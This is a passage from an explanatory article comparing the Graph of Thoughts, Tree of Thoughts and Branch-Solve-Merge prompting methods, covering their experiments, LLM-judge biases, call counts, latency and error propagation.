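One would expect this pattern if splitting causes the gain. The graph always sorts pieces of 16 digits, however long the list is, while the other methods have to handle the whole list at once. Longer lists do require more merges, with one for 32 digits and seven for 128.

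The comparison with simpler prompts is less evenly matched, because each step of the graph generates several versions while the simpler methods had a single attempt. For 64 digits, the graph's median error was about 65% lower than that of chain of thought and 83% lower than that of direct prompting, but the graph cost much more than either. Besta and colleagues left out their results for self-consistency, which they said added no relevant insight.

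The graph did better than the other methods on the remaining three tasks as well, and it always cost less than the wide tree.

The saving depends on how many attempts each method makes. When Fricke and colleagues re-implemented both methods for 128-number lists, Graph of Thoughts cost 5.0 cents per list and Tree of Thoughts 15.9 cents, a saving of almost 70%. They also warn that few prompting methods have been tuned systematically, so it is often unclear whether a method wins because of its structure or because of lucky settings.

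### Did the program use the correct answers?

A program that selects thoughts by comparing them with the correct answer is solving an easier problem than a user would face. The four tasks differ in whether the program does this.

In sorting, the program selects lists by error scope, which it computes from the input and the output. This is a perfect test of whether a list is correct, and it does not require an answer key. The program compares the result with a stored correct answer only at the end, to grade it.

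For set intersection, the score counts the elements that the output wrongly includes or leaves out. Computing this score requires the true intersection. A program can derive that from the two input sets, but doing so already solves the task.

Keyword counting has the same problem. Besta and colleagues define the score as the difference between the model's counts and the correct ones, and the plan uses this score to select among ten attempts at each passage. In the printed run, one passage names Italy, France, Iran and China twice each. Seven of the ten attempts gave the same wrong answer, counting each of these countries once. The program kept the only attempt with a single error. A user without the correct counts could not have made this selection.

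Each task has one score, so the trees presumably used it too. But a perfect evaluator can help the graph more, because the graph can select the best version of each part. Suppose a model sorts each half of a list correctly 20% of the time, and all attempts are independent. With five attempts at each half, the chance of at least one correct version is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and the chance of having one for both halves is about 45%. An attempt at the whole list succeeds only if both halves are right, which happens 4% of the time. Five such attempts contain a correct list only about 18% of the time, although the model has written just as many digits. These figures don't include the merge, which the graph still has to perform.

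Document merging has no correct answer to compare with, so GPT-3.5 itself scored each merged agreement from 0 to 10 for avoiding redundancy and again for retaining information. The program averaged three scores of each kind, then took the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either average is low.

The ratings in the printed run were not very reliable. The final agreement scored 5, 8 and 7 for redundancy, and two of its three scores for retained information were a perfect 10. However, it omitted one original's exemption for information the recipient already knew, and it stated twice which state's laws apply.

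Aggregation did not help in this run. The best first draft scored 6.87, and five attempts to merge the three best drafts scored between 5.62 and 6.60, so the program discarded them all. One of ten refinements then reached 7.78. The program picked the highest of ten noisy ratings and reported it as the final score, so the agreement would probably score somewhat lower if the model rated it again.

### Splitting or the graph?

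The graph's second advantage over the trees in sorting was that its plan contained a known algorithm for dividing the problem, while the trees had to improve versions of the whole list. Besta and colleagues attribute the gains to splitting the task into simpler subtasks, solving them independently and merging the results.

A tree could have used the same algorithm. In Tree of Thoughts, a state includes all the thoughts on its path, so early levels could sort the pieces one at a time and later levels could merge them. If the program kept only the best state at each level, it could send the same prompts as the graph and choose among the same kinds of candidates, so its accuracy should be about the same. It would take longer, because it would sort the pieces in sequence, whereas the graph shows that they can be sorted in parallel. Without a test of such a tree, we can't credit the 62% reduction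 to the graph form.

Later experiments give some idea of how well Graph of Thoughts performs when the program can't select the best result. In *Enhancing Graph of Thought*, Shin and Kim (2025) argued that access to the evaluation score is not an advantage of the graph's structure. They changed Graph of Thoughts to continue with a result of median quality, to simulate a random choice. They used GPT-4o mini to sort 100 lists of 128 numbers between 1 and 1,000, and 100 lists of 256 numbers between 1 and 1,500. The percentages below measure how closely the numbers in the output match those in the correct list.

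| Method | 128 numbers | 256 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 90.25% | 70.71% |
| Split, sort and merge in one reply | 72.13% | 49.50% |
| Copy the list, then sort it, in one reply | 90.41% | 83.17% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 92.28% | 75.58% |
| Graph of Thoughts | 90.98% | 84.37% |

On lists of 128 numbers, the graph was barely better than direct prompting and slightly worse than the tree. On lists of 256 numbers, it was almost 14 points ahead of direct prompting and 9 points ahead of the tree. This again suggests that splitting helps mainly with long lists. Unlike the method of Yao and colleagues, the tree in this experiment shows the model its earlier wrong answers instead of rating partial solutions, so the comparison does not directly apply to their method.

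The model did much better when it split, sorted and merged the list in separate calls. When it had to do all three in a single reply, it did much worse than with direct prompting. It left out many numbers while dividing the list and sometimes returned only the first piece instead of merging all four. Separate calls avoid part of this problem because the model does one shorter task in each.

However, a much simpler prompt, in which the model copied the list and then sorted it in the same reply, came within about one point of the graph. Much of the difficulty with long lists therefore seems to be keeping track of the input, and splitting is only one way to make that easier.

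The results also varied between models. On ten lists of 256 numbers each, the graph beat the tree by 2 points with Llama 3.1 405B and by 12 points with Mixtral 8×22B, but lost by 3 points with Claude 3 Haiku. With only ten lists per model, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Shin and Kim found almost no difference between the methods in document merging. Using the original documents and rating prompt, they measured 76.0% for direct prompting, 77.8% for chain of thought, 76.7% for Tree of Thoughts and 76.4% for Graph of Thoughts. The lead Graph of Thoughts had in the original experiment may therefore have come largely from selecting the highest-rated drafts.

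### What a sorting test can measure

Sorting digits doesn't require a language model, since ordinary code does it perfectly with very little computation. The evaluator in this experiment already counts how many copies of each digit the input contains, and writing out that many 0s, then that many 1s, and so on would produce the sorted list.

Sorting is still a useful test because researchers can make the lists longer and measure the errors exactly. They can see whether a model handles several short inputs better than one long one, and how many mistakes it makes when merging. The results are much less informative about tasks where no program can check whether a part is correct.

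They also don't show whether a model can find a good way to divide a problem, because Besta and colleagues wrote the plans themselves. Some problems have no obvious division. Shin and Kim left Graph of Thoughts out of their test on Frozen Lake, a puzzle in which the model has to cross a grid without stepping into a hole, because they saw no way to break the puzzle into smaller parts.

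## How does Branch-Solve-Merge divide a task into independent parts?

In Branch-Solve-Merge, the model decides how to divide the task, whereas Graph of Thoughts requires the user to supply the division. Branching, solving and merging each have their own prompt. Saha and colleagues tested this on tasks whose parts change from case to case. For example, when a model judges chatbot answers, a coding question calls for different criteria than a travel article, so no fixed list would suit both.

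### Three prompts and a short program

Let x be the task and p_θ the language model. The branch prompt produces k subtasks:

{x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵏ⁾} ~ p_θ(· | prompt_branch(x))

The sign ~ means that the model generates the text on the left from the prompt on the right. The solve prompt then goes out once for each subtask, and the merge prompt once at the end:

y⁽ⁱ⁾ ~ p_θ(· | prompt_solve(x⁽ⁱ⁾)), for i from 1 to k

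y ~ p_θ(· | prompt_merge(y⁽¹⁾, …, y⁽ᵏ⁾))

No solve prompt contains the result of another solve call, so the program can send the solve calls in any order or all at once. The model determines the number of parts, k, when it lists them, although the branch prompt can cap it. The program always runs the three stages once, in the same order, which makes the method a simple special case of a graph of thoughts.

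The program keeps the parts separate but does not check whether they divide the task well, so the model may list two parts that overlap or leave out one that matters.

### Judging two answers about a trip to Hawaii

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two chatbot answers is better, because human judges are slow and expensive. Two well-known faults of model judges are position bias, a tendency to favor an answer because of its place in the prompt, and length bias, a tendency to favor the longer answer.

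One of the examples that Saha and colleagues print is a writing question about a trip to Hawaii. The program handles it as follows:

1. The model reads the question, but neither answer, and lists up to five criteria with a short description of each. The list includes "Relevance", meaning how well an answer fits the question and covers the must-see attractions, and "Clarity".
2. For each criterion, a separate call shows the model the question, both answers and that criterion alone. The model gives each answer a score from 1 to 5 and is supposed to ignore everything else.
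3. The program adds up each answer's scores, and the higher total wins.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 with the answers in the opposite order. An answer wins overall only if it wins both times. Otherwise the verdict is a tie.

In the example, the model preferred answer B. The scores below are invented to show how the totals work.

| Criterion | A shown first | B shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A 4, B 5 | A 4, B 5 |
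| Clarity | A 4, B 4 | A 3, B 4 |
| Engagement | A 4, B 4 | A 3, B 5 |
| Total | A 12, B 13 | A 10, B 14 |

B wins in both orders here. If A had received 5 for both clarity and engagement when it came first, it would have won that round by 14 to 13, and the final verdict would have been a tie.

Saha and colleagues also wrote a merge prompt that gives the model all the scores and explanations and leaves the weighting to it. Summing the scores worked well, so they used the sum for all their reported results on judging. But the sum gives every criterion the same weight. An answer that scores 2 for accuracy and 5 for both clarity and engagement beats one that scores 5 for accuracy and 3 for the other two, by 12 points to 11.

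### What did each comparison isolate?

The test used MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, answers from six models, and about 3,000 verdicts by human experts. Each category has ten questions, so with 15 possible pairs of models and two turns, there are 300 pairs of answers per category. The table shows the results for the writing category, with Llama-2-70B-chat as the judge.

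| Method | Agreement with humans | Position bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, names the better answer | 0.43 | 51.66% | 54.88% |
| One call, scores both answers | 0.45 | 30.00% | 48.87% |
| Plan-and-solve | 0.43 | 43.00% | 54.13% |
| Self-consistency | 0.52 | 35.66% | 48.12% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | 0.55 | 17.33% | 39.09% |

Position bias is the share of pairs whose judgment changed when the answers swapped places. Every method in the table ran in both orders and returned a tie if the two judgments differed. The simplest version of the Llama judge gave different judgments in the two orders for more than half of the pairs.

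In the plan-and-solve version, the model listed criteria, then applied them all in one call. It agreed with people no more often than the judge without a plan. Listing criteria therefore did not help by itself, and Branch-Solve-Merge's 12-point gain over this version must come from the separate calls or the extra text they produce.

Self-consistency tests whether generating more text is enough to improve the judgments. The model judged the whole pair as many times as Branch-Solve-Merge had criteria, and the program took the majority verdict. This raised agreement from 0.43 to 0.52. Separate criteria added only three more points, or about nine pairs out of 300, which could be due to chance. The difference in position bias is much larger, at 18 points or 55 pairs.

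So Branch-Solve-Merge made the judge much more consistent than repeated sampling did, but hardly more accurate. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict in both orders.

Some of the gain in consistency may come from how the program combines judgments. Asking for two scores instead of a winner cut position bias from 51.66% to 30.00% without splitting the task. Branch-Solve-Merge also uses scores and adds up several of them, so random errors partly cancel out. In a smaller test on 100 pairs, raising the maximum number of criteria from two to five lowered position bias from 22% to 12%, while agreement stayed between 0.50 and 0.53. Scoring the whole answers five times and adding up those scores might also have improved consistency, but Saha and colleagues did not include this control.

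The figures for length bias are harder to interpret. They show how often the judge failed to prefer the shorter answer when people did. If ties count as failures, a judge that contradicts itself less often will score better even if its bias toward long answers has not changed. Saha and colleagues suggest another explanation, that length can influence at most one criterion when the model judges each criterion separately.

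The agreement figures above compare the judge with each human vote. When Saha and colleagues compared it with the majority vote on each pair, Branch-Solve-Merge raised Llama's score from 0.48 to 0.53, a gain of five points instead of 12.

### Where do the headline figures come from?

The paper's summary reports that agreement rose by up to 26 points and position bias fell by up to 50 points. Both figures come from the science and technology (STEM) questions, on which a single Llama call did badly.

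| Category | Agreement, one call | Agreement, Branch-Solve-Merge | Agreement, GPT-4 in one call | Position bias, one call | Position bias, Branch-Solve-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 51.66% | 17.33% |
| Roleplay | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 29.66% | 11.00% |
| Extraction | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 70.66% | 31.33% |
| STEM | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 59.33% | 10.33% |
| Humanities | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 59.00% | 18.00% |
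| Coding | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 52.33% | 25.66% |
| Reasoning | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 38.00% | 20.33% |
| Math | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 45.66% | 17.66% |

Agreement rose in all eight categories, by between 6 and 26 points, and Llama caught up with GPT-4 in three of them. But outside the writing category, Saha and colleagues compared Branch-Solve-Merge only with a single call. On the writing questions, self-consistency gained nine points over a single call, compared with 12 for Branch-Solve-Merge. They didn't test self-consistency on STEM, where Branch-Solve-Merge gained 26 points, so it is unknown how much of that gain self-consistency would have achieved.

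For coding, reasoning and math, the judges also received a reference answer written by GPT-4. Without it, Branch-Solve-Merge raised agreement only from 0.46 to 0.48 on 100 reasoning pairs, because judging clarity and completeness separately does little to help a model that can't tell whether a solution is right.

GPT-4 gained little as a judge. Its agreement on the writing questions rose from 0.59 to 0.62, and its position bias fell from 17.33% to 17.00%, a difference of one pair in 300. There may have been little room for improvement. *MindTailor* (2026) quotes figures from MT-Bench's creators showing that human judges agreed with each other about 63% of the time when ties counted as a possible verdict.

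Among the other judges, agreement rose by five points for Vicuna-33B, a mid-sized open model, but by only two for Llama-2-7B-chat, the smallest. Weaker judges therefore did not always gain more. The method depends on a model that can judge a single criterion reasonably well.

### Writing a story from ten concepts

The second task was to write a short, coherent story that includes ten given concepts. Models tend to leave some out or to force them all in and weaken the plot.

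For story writing, the branch prompt fixes the number of parts at two. The model proposes a topic and divides the concepts into two groups. In two separate solve calls, it then writes one paragraph per group, using the shared topic. In the merge call, the model receives both paragraphs and both groups of concepts, and combines the paragraphs into a single story.

Only the topic connects the two halves while the model writes them. It doesn't settle names, places or events, so the merge call has to reconcile these, which is much harder than adding up scores.

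Saha and colleagues ran the test on 100 sets of concepts.

| Method | All concepts present, Llama-2-7B | Concepts missing, Llama-2-7B | All concepts present, Llama-2-70B | Concepts missing, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 15% | 17.3% | 22% | 27.2% |
| Plan-and-solve | 13% | 18.0% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Best of several stories | 19% | 16.6% | 24% | 20.1% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | 23% | 15.5% | 28% | 14.7% |

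The 12% improvement in the paper's summary refers to missing concepts, which Branch-Solve-Merge reduced from 27.2% to 14.7% with the larger model, or from about 2.7 to 1.5 per story. The share of stories with every concept rose by only six points, from 22% to 28%. That was four points higher than when the model wrote several stories and picked the best one itself.

Of the 72 stories that still lacked a concept, Saha and colleagues attribute 60 to the solve calls, which omitted concepts even from the shorter lists, and 12 to the merge. They conclude that splitting the list further could help. But that would require more merges, and the merge was less reliable than its 12 failures suggest. At most 40 stories can have reached it with both halves complete, and it dropped a concept from 12 of them, or at least 30%.

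A program could have caught many of the omissions by checking whether a word appears in a paragraph, which takes a line or two of code. It could then have requested a new paragraph before merging. Branch-Solve-Merge has no such step, so an error in any part passes unchecked into the final result.

When GPT-4 compared the stories for quality, it preferred the merged ones to those from a single call 93% of the time. It judged each pair in both orders, which guards against position bias but not length bias, and a story made from two paragraphs may well be longer. No human readers took part. The merge call also lets the model rewrite its draft, and revision alone had considerably raised GPT-4's grades in the Tree of Thoughts creative writing test. A fairer comparison would have given the single-call story a round of revision too.

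Both experiments split the task only once. Saha and colleagues mention that a model could divide each part again, but left this out because of the cost. They did not measure whether parallel calls saved time.

### Do separate criteria still help?

Two of the original researchers, Swarnadeep Saha and Xian Li, later returned to a single chain of reasoning. With colleagues, they trained a judge called EvalPlanner, described in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha et al., 2025). EvalPlanner first writes a plan for judging the answers using only the question, as the branch prompt does. It then carries out the whole plan in the same reply, so later checks can use earlier ones.

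EvalPlanner can write its plan in any form. For a question that asks for two facts about a pub, it listed three checks and worked out the correct answer for comparison. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known better answer, judges with free-form plans scored 86.8%, compared with 83.9% for judges that had to write a list of criteria. Training mattered more than the plan. A version trained to give verdicts without reasoning scored 86.2%, and further training on good and bad examples of planning and judging raised EvalPlanner's score to 90.5%.

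A judge model can also learn to set criteria without being prompted to. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for correct verdicts and gave it an additional reward only when it was right with the responses in both orders. During training, the model began to outline criteria, write its own reference answers and recheck its conclusions.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of separate calls. Three inexpensive current models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, received the same criteria both one per call and all in one call. Separate calls are meant to prevent the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others. Each model rated essays, dialogues and other texts from nine datasets with human ratings, giving 27 comparisons.

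In 16 of these, the two ways were about equally accurate, and seven were inconclusive. Each way was more accurate in two of the other four. Luna and Gemini did about six points better on learners' essays when they saw all the criteria together. With separate calls, Luna did five points better on long answers to general questions, and Gemini did between four and five points better on replies from chat assistants. Separate calls required almost five times as many requests but cost only 1.23 to 1.82 times as much, because the judge has to write an explanation for every criterion either way.

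These judges rated one text at a time, whereas Saha and colleagues had theirs compare two. Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026), in *SESSE*, tested separate questions on pairs. Their program collects a judge's past mistakes, has the model turn them into questions such as which answer better meets some requirement, and sends each relevant question in its own call. The majority of the replies decides. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, leaving out ties, the results were as follows:

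| Judge | One overall verdict | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% |

The difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash could be chance, but the two weaker judges did significantly worse with separate questions, even though the full version used about 282 calls per pair. The effect also varied widely by type of request. On requests that a chatbot should refuse, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 91.5%, because some of the questions were specifically about refusal. On harmless requests that look dangerous, its accuracy fell by more than a quarter, because the program applied the same safety questions to them.

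Another option is to use criteria only when an answer is difficult to judge. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge each pair of answers ten times and added a checklist only when the verdicts disagreed. Across six kinds of checklist, this produced a significant improvement in 20 of 48 cases. It produced no significant improvement when the models scored single answers instead of comparing two.

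### Is there still a bias to remove?

Branch-Solve-Merge had its largest effect on position bias, and the best current judges show little of it. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of answers for seven judges, each of which gave its verdict in a single call. After subtracting the changes that occur by chance when a judge receives the same prompt twice, they found that swapping changed 37 in every 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both from 2024. For five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was at most 6. The newer models also marked down padded answers, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded.

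Small and cheap models still vary a great deal in how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 21 judges on MT-Bench, the benchmark that Saha and colleagues used. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first answer almost exactly half the time, while Qwen 3 8B was off from half by 19 percentage points. In *BayesJudge* (2026), a test on summaries, 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts depended on the order, and in 794 of those it consistently favored whichever summary came second.

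Even when a judge is biased, using separate criteria may not reduce the bias. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, and found position bias in all eight. When the researchers replaced the overall question with one question for each of six criteria and averaged the results, average bias across all tests rose slightly for six models, stayed the same for one and fell for one. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes position bias completely, with only two requests.

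### What the criteria contain

Criteria seem to help most when they bring in information that the judge lacks. *Thomson* (2026) describes a judge that derives its criteria from an expert's answer to the same question. This closed most of the gap between human experts and a judge that gives one overall score. But the new judge had the expert's answer as well as separate criteria, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from splitting the evaluation into criteria.

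In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), twelve judges graded exam answers with varying amounts of guidance. Access to the official answer accounted for nearly all the difference in their grading, while detailed criteria made it only slightly more consistent. This fits the results on MT-Bench's reasoning questions, where splitting the task gained ten points with a reference answer and two without one.

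Researchers still use separate calls for reasons other than average accuracy. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, has a judge check 15 criteria per task in independent calls, so that a strong point can't make up for a missing one. *SIGMA* (2026) uses the same arrangement to train a model on its own verdicts. The user can also see which requirement an answer failed, and a person can recheck that verdict without judging the whole answer again.

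## How do the three differ in calls, waiting time and the spread of errors?

Tree of Thoughts, Graph of Thoughts and Branch-Solve-Merge all make several model calls per problem, but they differ in what a branch represents and how much of the problem each call includes.

| | Tree of Thoughts | Graph of Thoughts | Branch-Solve-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a branch? | An alternative | A part or an alternative | A part |
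| Who designs the split? | People choose the kind of step, and the model proposes the steps | The user, before the run | The model, during the run |
| What can a call see? | The problem and the thoughts on its own path | The earlier thoughts that the plan passes to it | When solving, its own part but no other part's result |
| Who evaluates? | Usually the model, by rating or voting | A program, the model or a person | Nobody |
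| Does it merge results? | No | Yes, wherever the plan calls for it | Yes, once at the end |
| Can it go back? | Yes with depth-first search, no with breadth-first search | It can correct a result but not change the plan | No |

### Which method contains which?

A chain of thought is a tree with one candidate at each level, so the evaluator has nothing to choose between. Yao and colleagues describe direct prompting, chain of thought, self-consistency and self-refinement as special cases of Tree of Thoughts, with trees of limited depth and breadth.

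Self-consistency can also be described as a form of Branch-Solve-Merge. Saha and colleagues point out that the branch step then repeats the whole problem instead of dividing it, and the merge step takes a majority vote. Besta and colleagues' survey classifies self-consistency as a tree of depth one. The two descriptions are compatible, because a tree shows the separate chains but not the vote that combines their answers.

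Branch-Solve-Merge uses one fixed graph, which the survey calls a one-level double tree because it branches once and merges once.

"Graph of Thoughts" (Besta et al.) states that its transformations include all those of chains and trees. This is true of the shapes a run can produce, but less so of how the program controls the run. The depth-first search in Tree of Thoughts can return to an earlier state depending on results during the run, which a plan fixed beforehand, as in Graph of Thoughts, can't do.

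If one method includes another as a special case, the general method can always do at least as well, because it can be run with the same settings. A test in which a graph beats a tree therefore shows only that one particular program beat another, not that every graph is better than every tree.

### How many calls does one task take?

Suppose the task is to count how often a text of 16 paragraphs names each country. The three methods could handle it as follows:

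- **Tree of Thoughts:** Four calls each propose a way to count, such as going through the text in order or taking one country at a time. A vote picks the best plan. Four more calls each count the countries in the whole text, and a second vote picks one of the counts.
- **Graph of Thoughts:** One call splits the text into four passages, and four calls count one passage each. Two calls then merge the counts in pairs, and a last call merges the two results.
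- **Branch-Solve-Merge:** One call lists four groups of paragraphs, four calls count one group each, and one call adds up all four counts.

| Method | Sum | Calls | Longest dependent path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | 4 plans + 1 vote + 4 counts + 1 vote | 10 | 4 (plan, vote, count, vote) |
| Graph of Thoughts | 1 split + 4 counts + 3 merges | 8 | 4 (split, count, merge, merge) |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | 1 branch + 4 counts + 1 merge | 6 | 3 (branch, count, merge) |

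With n parts, where n is a power of two, the graph takes 2n calls and has a path of 2 + log₂ n, while Branch-Solve-Merge takes n + 2 calls and its path stays at 3. If each of the 16 paragraphs were a separate part, the graph would need 32 calls and a path of 6, and Branch-Solve-Merge would need 18 calls. But Branch-Solve-Merge's single merge call would have to add up 16 lists at once, while each merge in the graph handles only two.

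Extra attempts add calls without lengthening the path, as long as they run in parallel. In Yao and colleagues' writing task, the tree used five candidates and five votes at each of its two levels, which took 20 calls but still had a path of 4 sequential calls. Besta and colleagues report a run on this kind of counting task with one call to split the text, ten attempts at each of four passages, and three attempts at each of three merges. It took 1 + 40 + 9 = 50 calls, also with a path of 4.

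Scoring can lengthen the path. In that run, a program scored the replies, so scoring required no calls. If the model had rated each of the 49 counts and merges once, the total would have risen to 99 calls. The path would have grown from 4 calls to 7, because each of the three stages after the split would have added a round of rating.

Depth-first search has much longer chains of dependent calls because it explores one state after another. The crossword program could take up to 100 search steps per puzzle, so more than 100 calls might have had to run in sequence.

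Ordinary code can shorten the path by replacing some of the model calls. A program can split the text at paragraph breaks and add up the counts, which leaves only the four counting calls, all in parallel. Saha and colleagues similarly summed their judge's scores in code. With five criteria and both orders of the answers, their judge takes 1 + 5 × 2 = 11 calls, but its path is only 2 calls long.

### Why is the path not the same as the wait?

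The length of the longest dependent path is the number of calls on it, but some calls take much longer than others. In Besta and colleagues' prompts, the split call writes out every passage in full. For a 1,600-token text, it would probably generate more text than all the other calls in the eight-call graph combined. If it listed paragraph numbers instead, it would be much faster, but the path would still be four calls long.

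A method with a longer path of sequential calls can still finish sooner. Skeleton-of-Thought first lists the points of an answer and then expands them in parallel, so its path is two calls long, compared with one for a direct answer. Yet it produced answers up to 2.69 times as fast, according to the survey by Besta and colleagues, because no single call has to write the whole answer.

### Why do more calls use more tokens?

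Each prompt has to repeat the instructions and whatever part of the source text the call needs. Suppose each of the 16 paragraphs has 100 tokens, and each call needs 600 tokens of instructions and worked examples. Leaving out the short plans and counts that pass between calls, the model reads the following amounts:

| Method | Source text | Instructions and examples | Total tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
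| One call | 1,600 | 600 | 2,200 |
| Tree of Thoughts, 10 calls | 16,000 | 6,000 | 22,000 |
| Graph of Thoughts, 8 calls | 3,200 | 4,800 | 8,000 |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, 6 calls | 3,200 | 3,600 | 6,800 |

The tree uses many input tokens because all ten calls, including the votes, process the whole text. The dividing methods process it only twice, once to split it and once to count. Their input is mainly repeated instructions, which increase with the number of parts. With 16 parts, the graph would process 22,400 tokens, slightly more than the tree.

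Dividing a task reduces the model's reading only if the source text can be divided too. When Branch-Solve-Merge judges two chatbot answers, each criterion applies to the answers as a whole. Judging five criteria with the answers shown in both orders therefore requires the model to read the question and both answers ten times.

In Yao and colleagues' writing task, prompts also made up a larger share of the tokens with Tree of Thoughts than with chain of thought. Tree of Thoughts generated about four times as many tokens (4,000 against 900), but its prompts were about seven times as long (2,900 against 400).

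Repeated prompts may also explain an inconsistency in the Game of 24 figures. Tree of Thoughts lists 5,500 generated tokens and 1,400 prompt tokens per puzzle, at a cost of $0.74. In 2023, GPT-4 cost 6 cents per thousand generated tokens and 3 cents per thousand prompt tokens, which fits the paper's other cost figures to within a cent. At those prices, each puzzle should have cost only $0.37. A total of about 14,000 prompt tokens would bring the cost to about $0.74, so 1,400 is probably a mistake. If so, the prompts cost more than the generated text.

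### Latency and volume

Besta and colleagues compare the methods in general terms, using two measures. Latency is the number of hops it takes to reach the final thought. The volume of a thought is the number of earlier thoughts from which a path leads to it, or in other words, all those that could have influenced it. For N thoughts and k branches, they give these values:

| Method | Latency | Volume |
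|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | N | N |
| Self-consistency | N/k | N/k |
| Tree of Thoughts | logₖ N | O(logₖ N) |
| Graph of Thoughts | logₖ N | N |

In a tree where every thought has k successors, each level has k times as many thoughts as the one above, so N thoughts fit into about logₖ N levels. The path to a thought at the bottom passes through one thought per level, so the volume is also about logₖ N. Besta and colleagues build the graph by joining the tree's lowest level to a mirror image of the tree, in which the branches merge again.

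If each thought branches into four (k = 4) over two levels, the tree has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 thoughts. A thought at the bottom is two hops from the start, and only two earlier thoughts could have influenced it. Merging the 16 bottom thoughts into four and then into one adds five more, for a total of 26. The final thought is four hops from the start and has a volume of 25, meaning that all 25 earlier thoughts could have influenced it. A single chain would need 25 hops to reach the same volume.

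The analysis assumes that every thought takes the same amount of time, that total computation is of the same order for every method, and that there is enough capacity to run a whole level in parallel. The table shows only how fast latency grows, so it doesn't reflect that the double tree is twice as deep as the simple one. The result for Graph of Thoughts applies only to this shape, since a graph could also be a single long chain, with the latency of a chain.

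Volume counts the earlier thoughts that could have influenced the answer, and a wrong thought can influence it as easily as a right one. If the count for one passage leaves out Italy, that count still adds to the volume of the final total but doesn't make the total more accurate.

Volume also doesn't count the source text that each call receives. In the country example, the graph's final total has a volume of 7 because it draws on the split, the four counts and the first two merges. A final count in the tree has a volume of 1 because the plan is the only earlier thought on its path. But the call that produced that count received all 16 paragraphs, while no counting call in the graph received more than four. The tree's volume excludes the rejected counts too, although the vote compared them with the winner.

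### Steps and parts that must all be right

Suppose a task takes n steps in sequence. Each step is right with probability p if all the earlier ones were right, and a single mistake spoils the answer. The probability of a right answer is then

p × p × … × p = pⁿ

If n separate parts are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the probability that all are right is also pⁿ. With p = 0.95 and n = 10, that is about 0.60. Running the parts in parallel therefore doesn't make a fully correct answer more likely unless dividing the task also raises p.

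*Faith and Fate* (2023), a study of why language models fail at long multiplication and logic puzzles, contains proofs for both cases. In the proof for separate parts, the merge is perfect, but wrong parts may occasionally combine into a right answer. In the counting task, this would happen if one passage's count was one Argentina too low and another's was one too high.

In the proof for chains, a later step may also return to the right result by luck. If ε = 1 − p is the chance of an error at each step and c is the chance of recovering from an earlier one, the probability of being right after n steps is

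sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

With ε = 0.05 and c = 0.01, the probability of being correct after ten steps is about 62%, slightly above the 60% without recovery. In very long chains, it levels off at c/(c + ε), or about 17%, instead of falling to zero.

Chains and parts differ more in how far an error spreads. In a chain, a mistake in the third of ten steps can spoil the seven that follow, while a mistake in the third of ten separate parts spoils only that part. If each step or part has a 5% chance of introducing a mistake and the chain never recovers from one, then on average 95% of the separate parts are right, but only 76% of the steps in the chain. This difference matters when a partly correct result is useful, as with a list of counts, but not when a single error makes the whole result useless.

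*Faith and Fate* distinguishes local errors, where the model calculates wrongly from correct inputs, from propagated errors, where it calculates correctly from wrong inputs. For GPT-4 and a version of GPT-3 trained on the tasks, propagated errors were usually more common. But among the models' solutions that reached the correct answer when multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% contained at least one error along the way. The formula pⁿ can therefore underestimate the chance of a correct answer when a model partly recalls or guesses it.

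### Alternatives, and how to choose among them

If each of m independent alternatives is right with probability q, and a perfect checker recognizes a right answer, the probability of success is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

For q = 0.3 and m = 5, this is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Both conditions often do not hold in practice, and the table shows how much difference that can make.

| Five attempts, each right 30% of the time on average | Chance of a right answer |
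|---|---|
| Independent attempts, perfect checker | 83% |
| Model can't solve half of the problems, perfect checker | 49% |
| Independent attempts, imperfect checker | 61% |
| Independent attempts, random choice | 30% |

In the second row, the model fails on half of the problems every time and solves each of the others 60% of the time. The average success rate is still 30%, but more attempts can't raise the share of problems solved above 50%. GPT-4's chains in the Game of 24 showed a similar pattern.

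Besta and colleagues' printed counting run shows how errors can cluster by passage. Of ten attempts at each of four passages, none were right on the first two, six were right on the third and all ten were right on the fourth, for 40% overall. If every attempt had an independent 40% chance of being right, all ten attempts at a given passage would fail only about 0.6% of the time. The first passage names Argentina three times, and no attempt gave a count above two.

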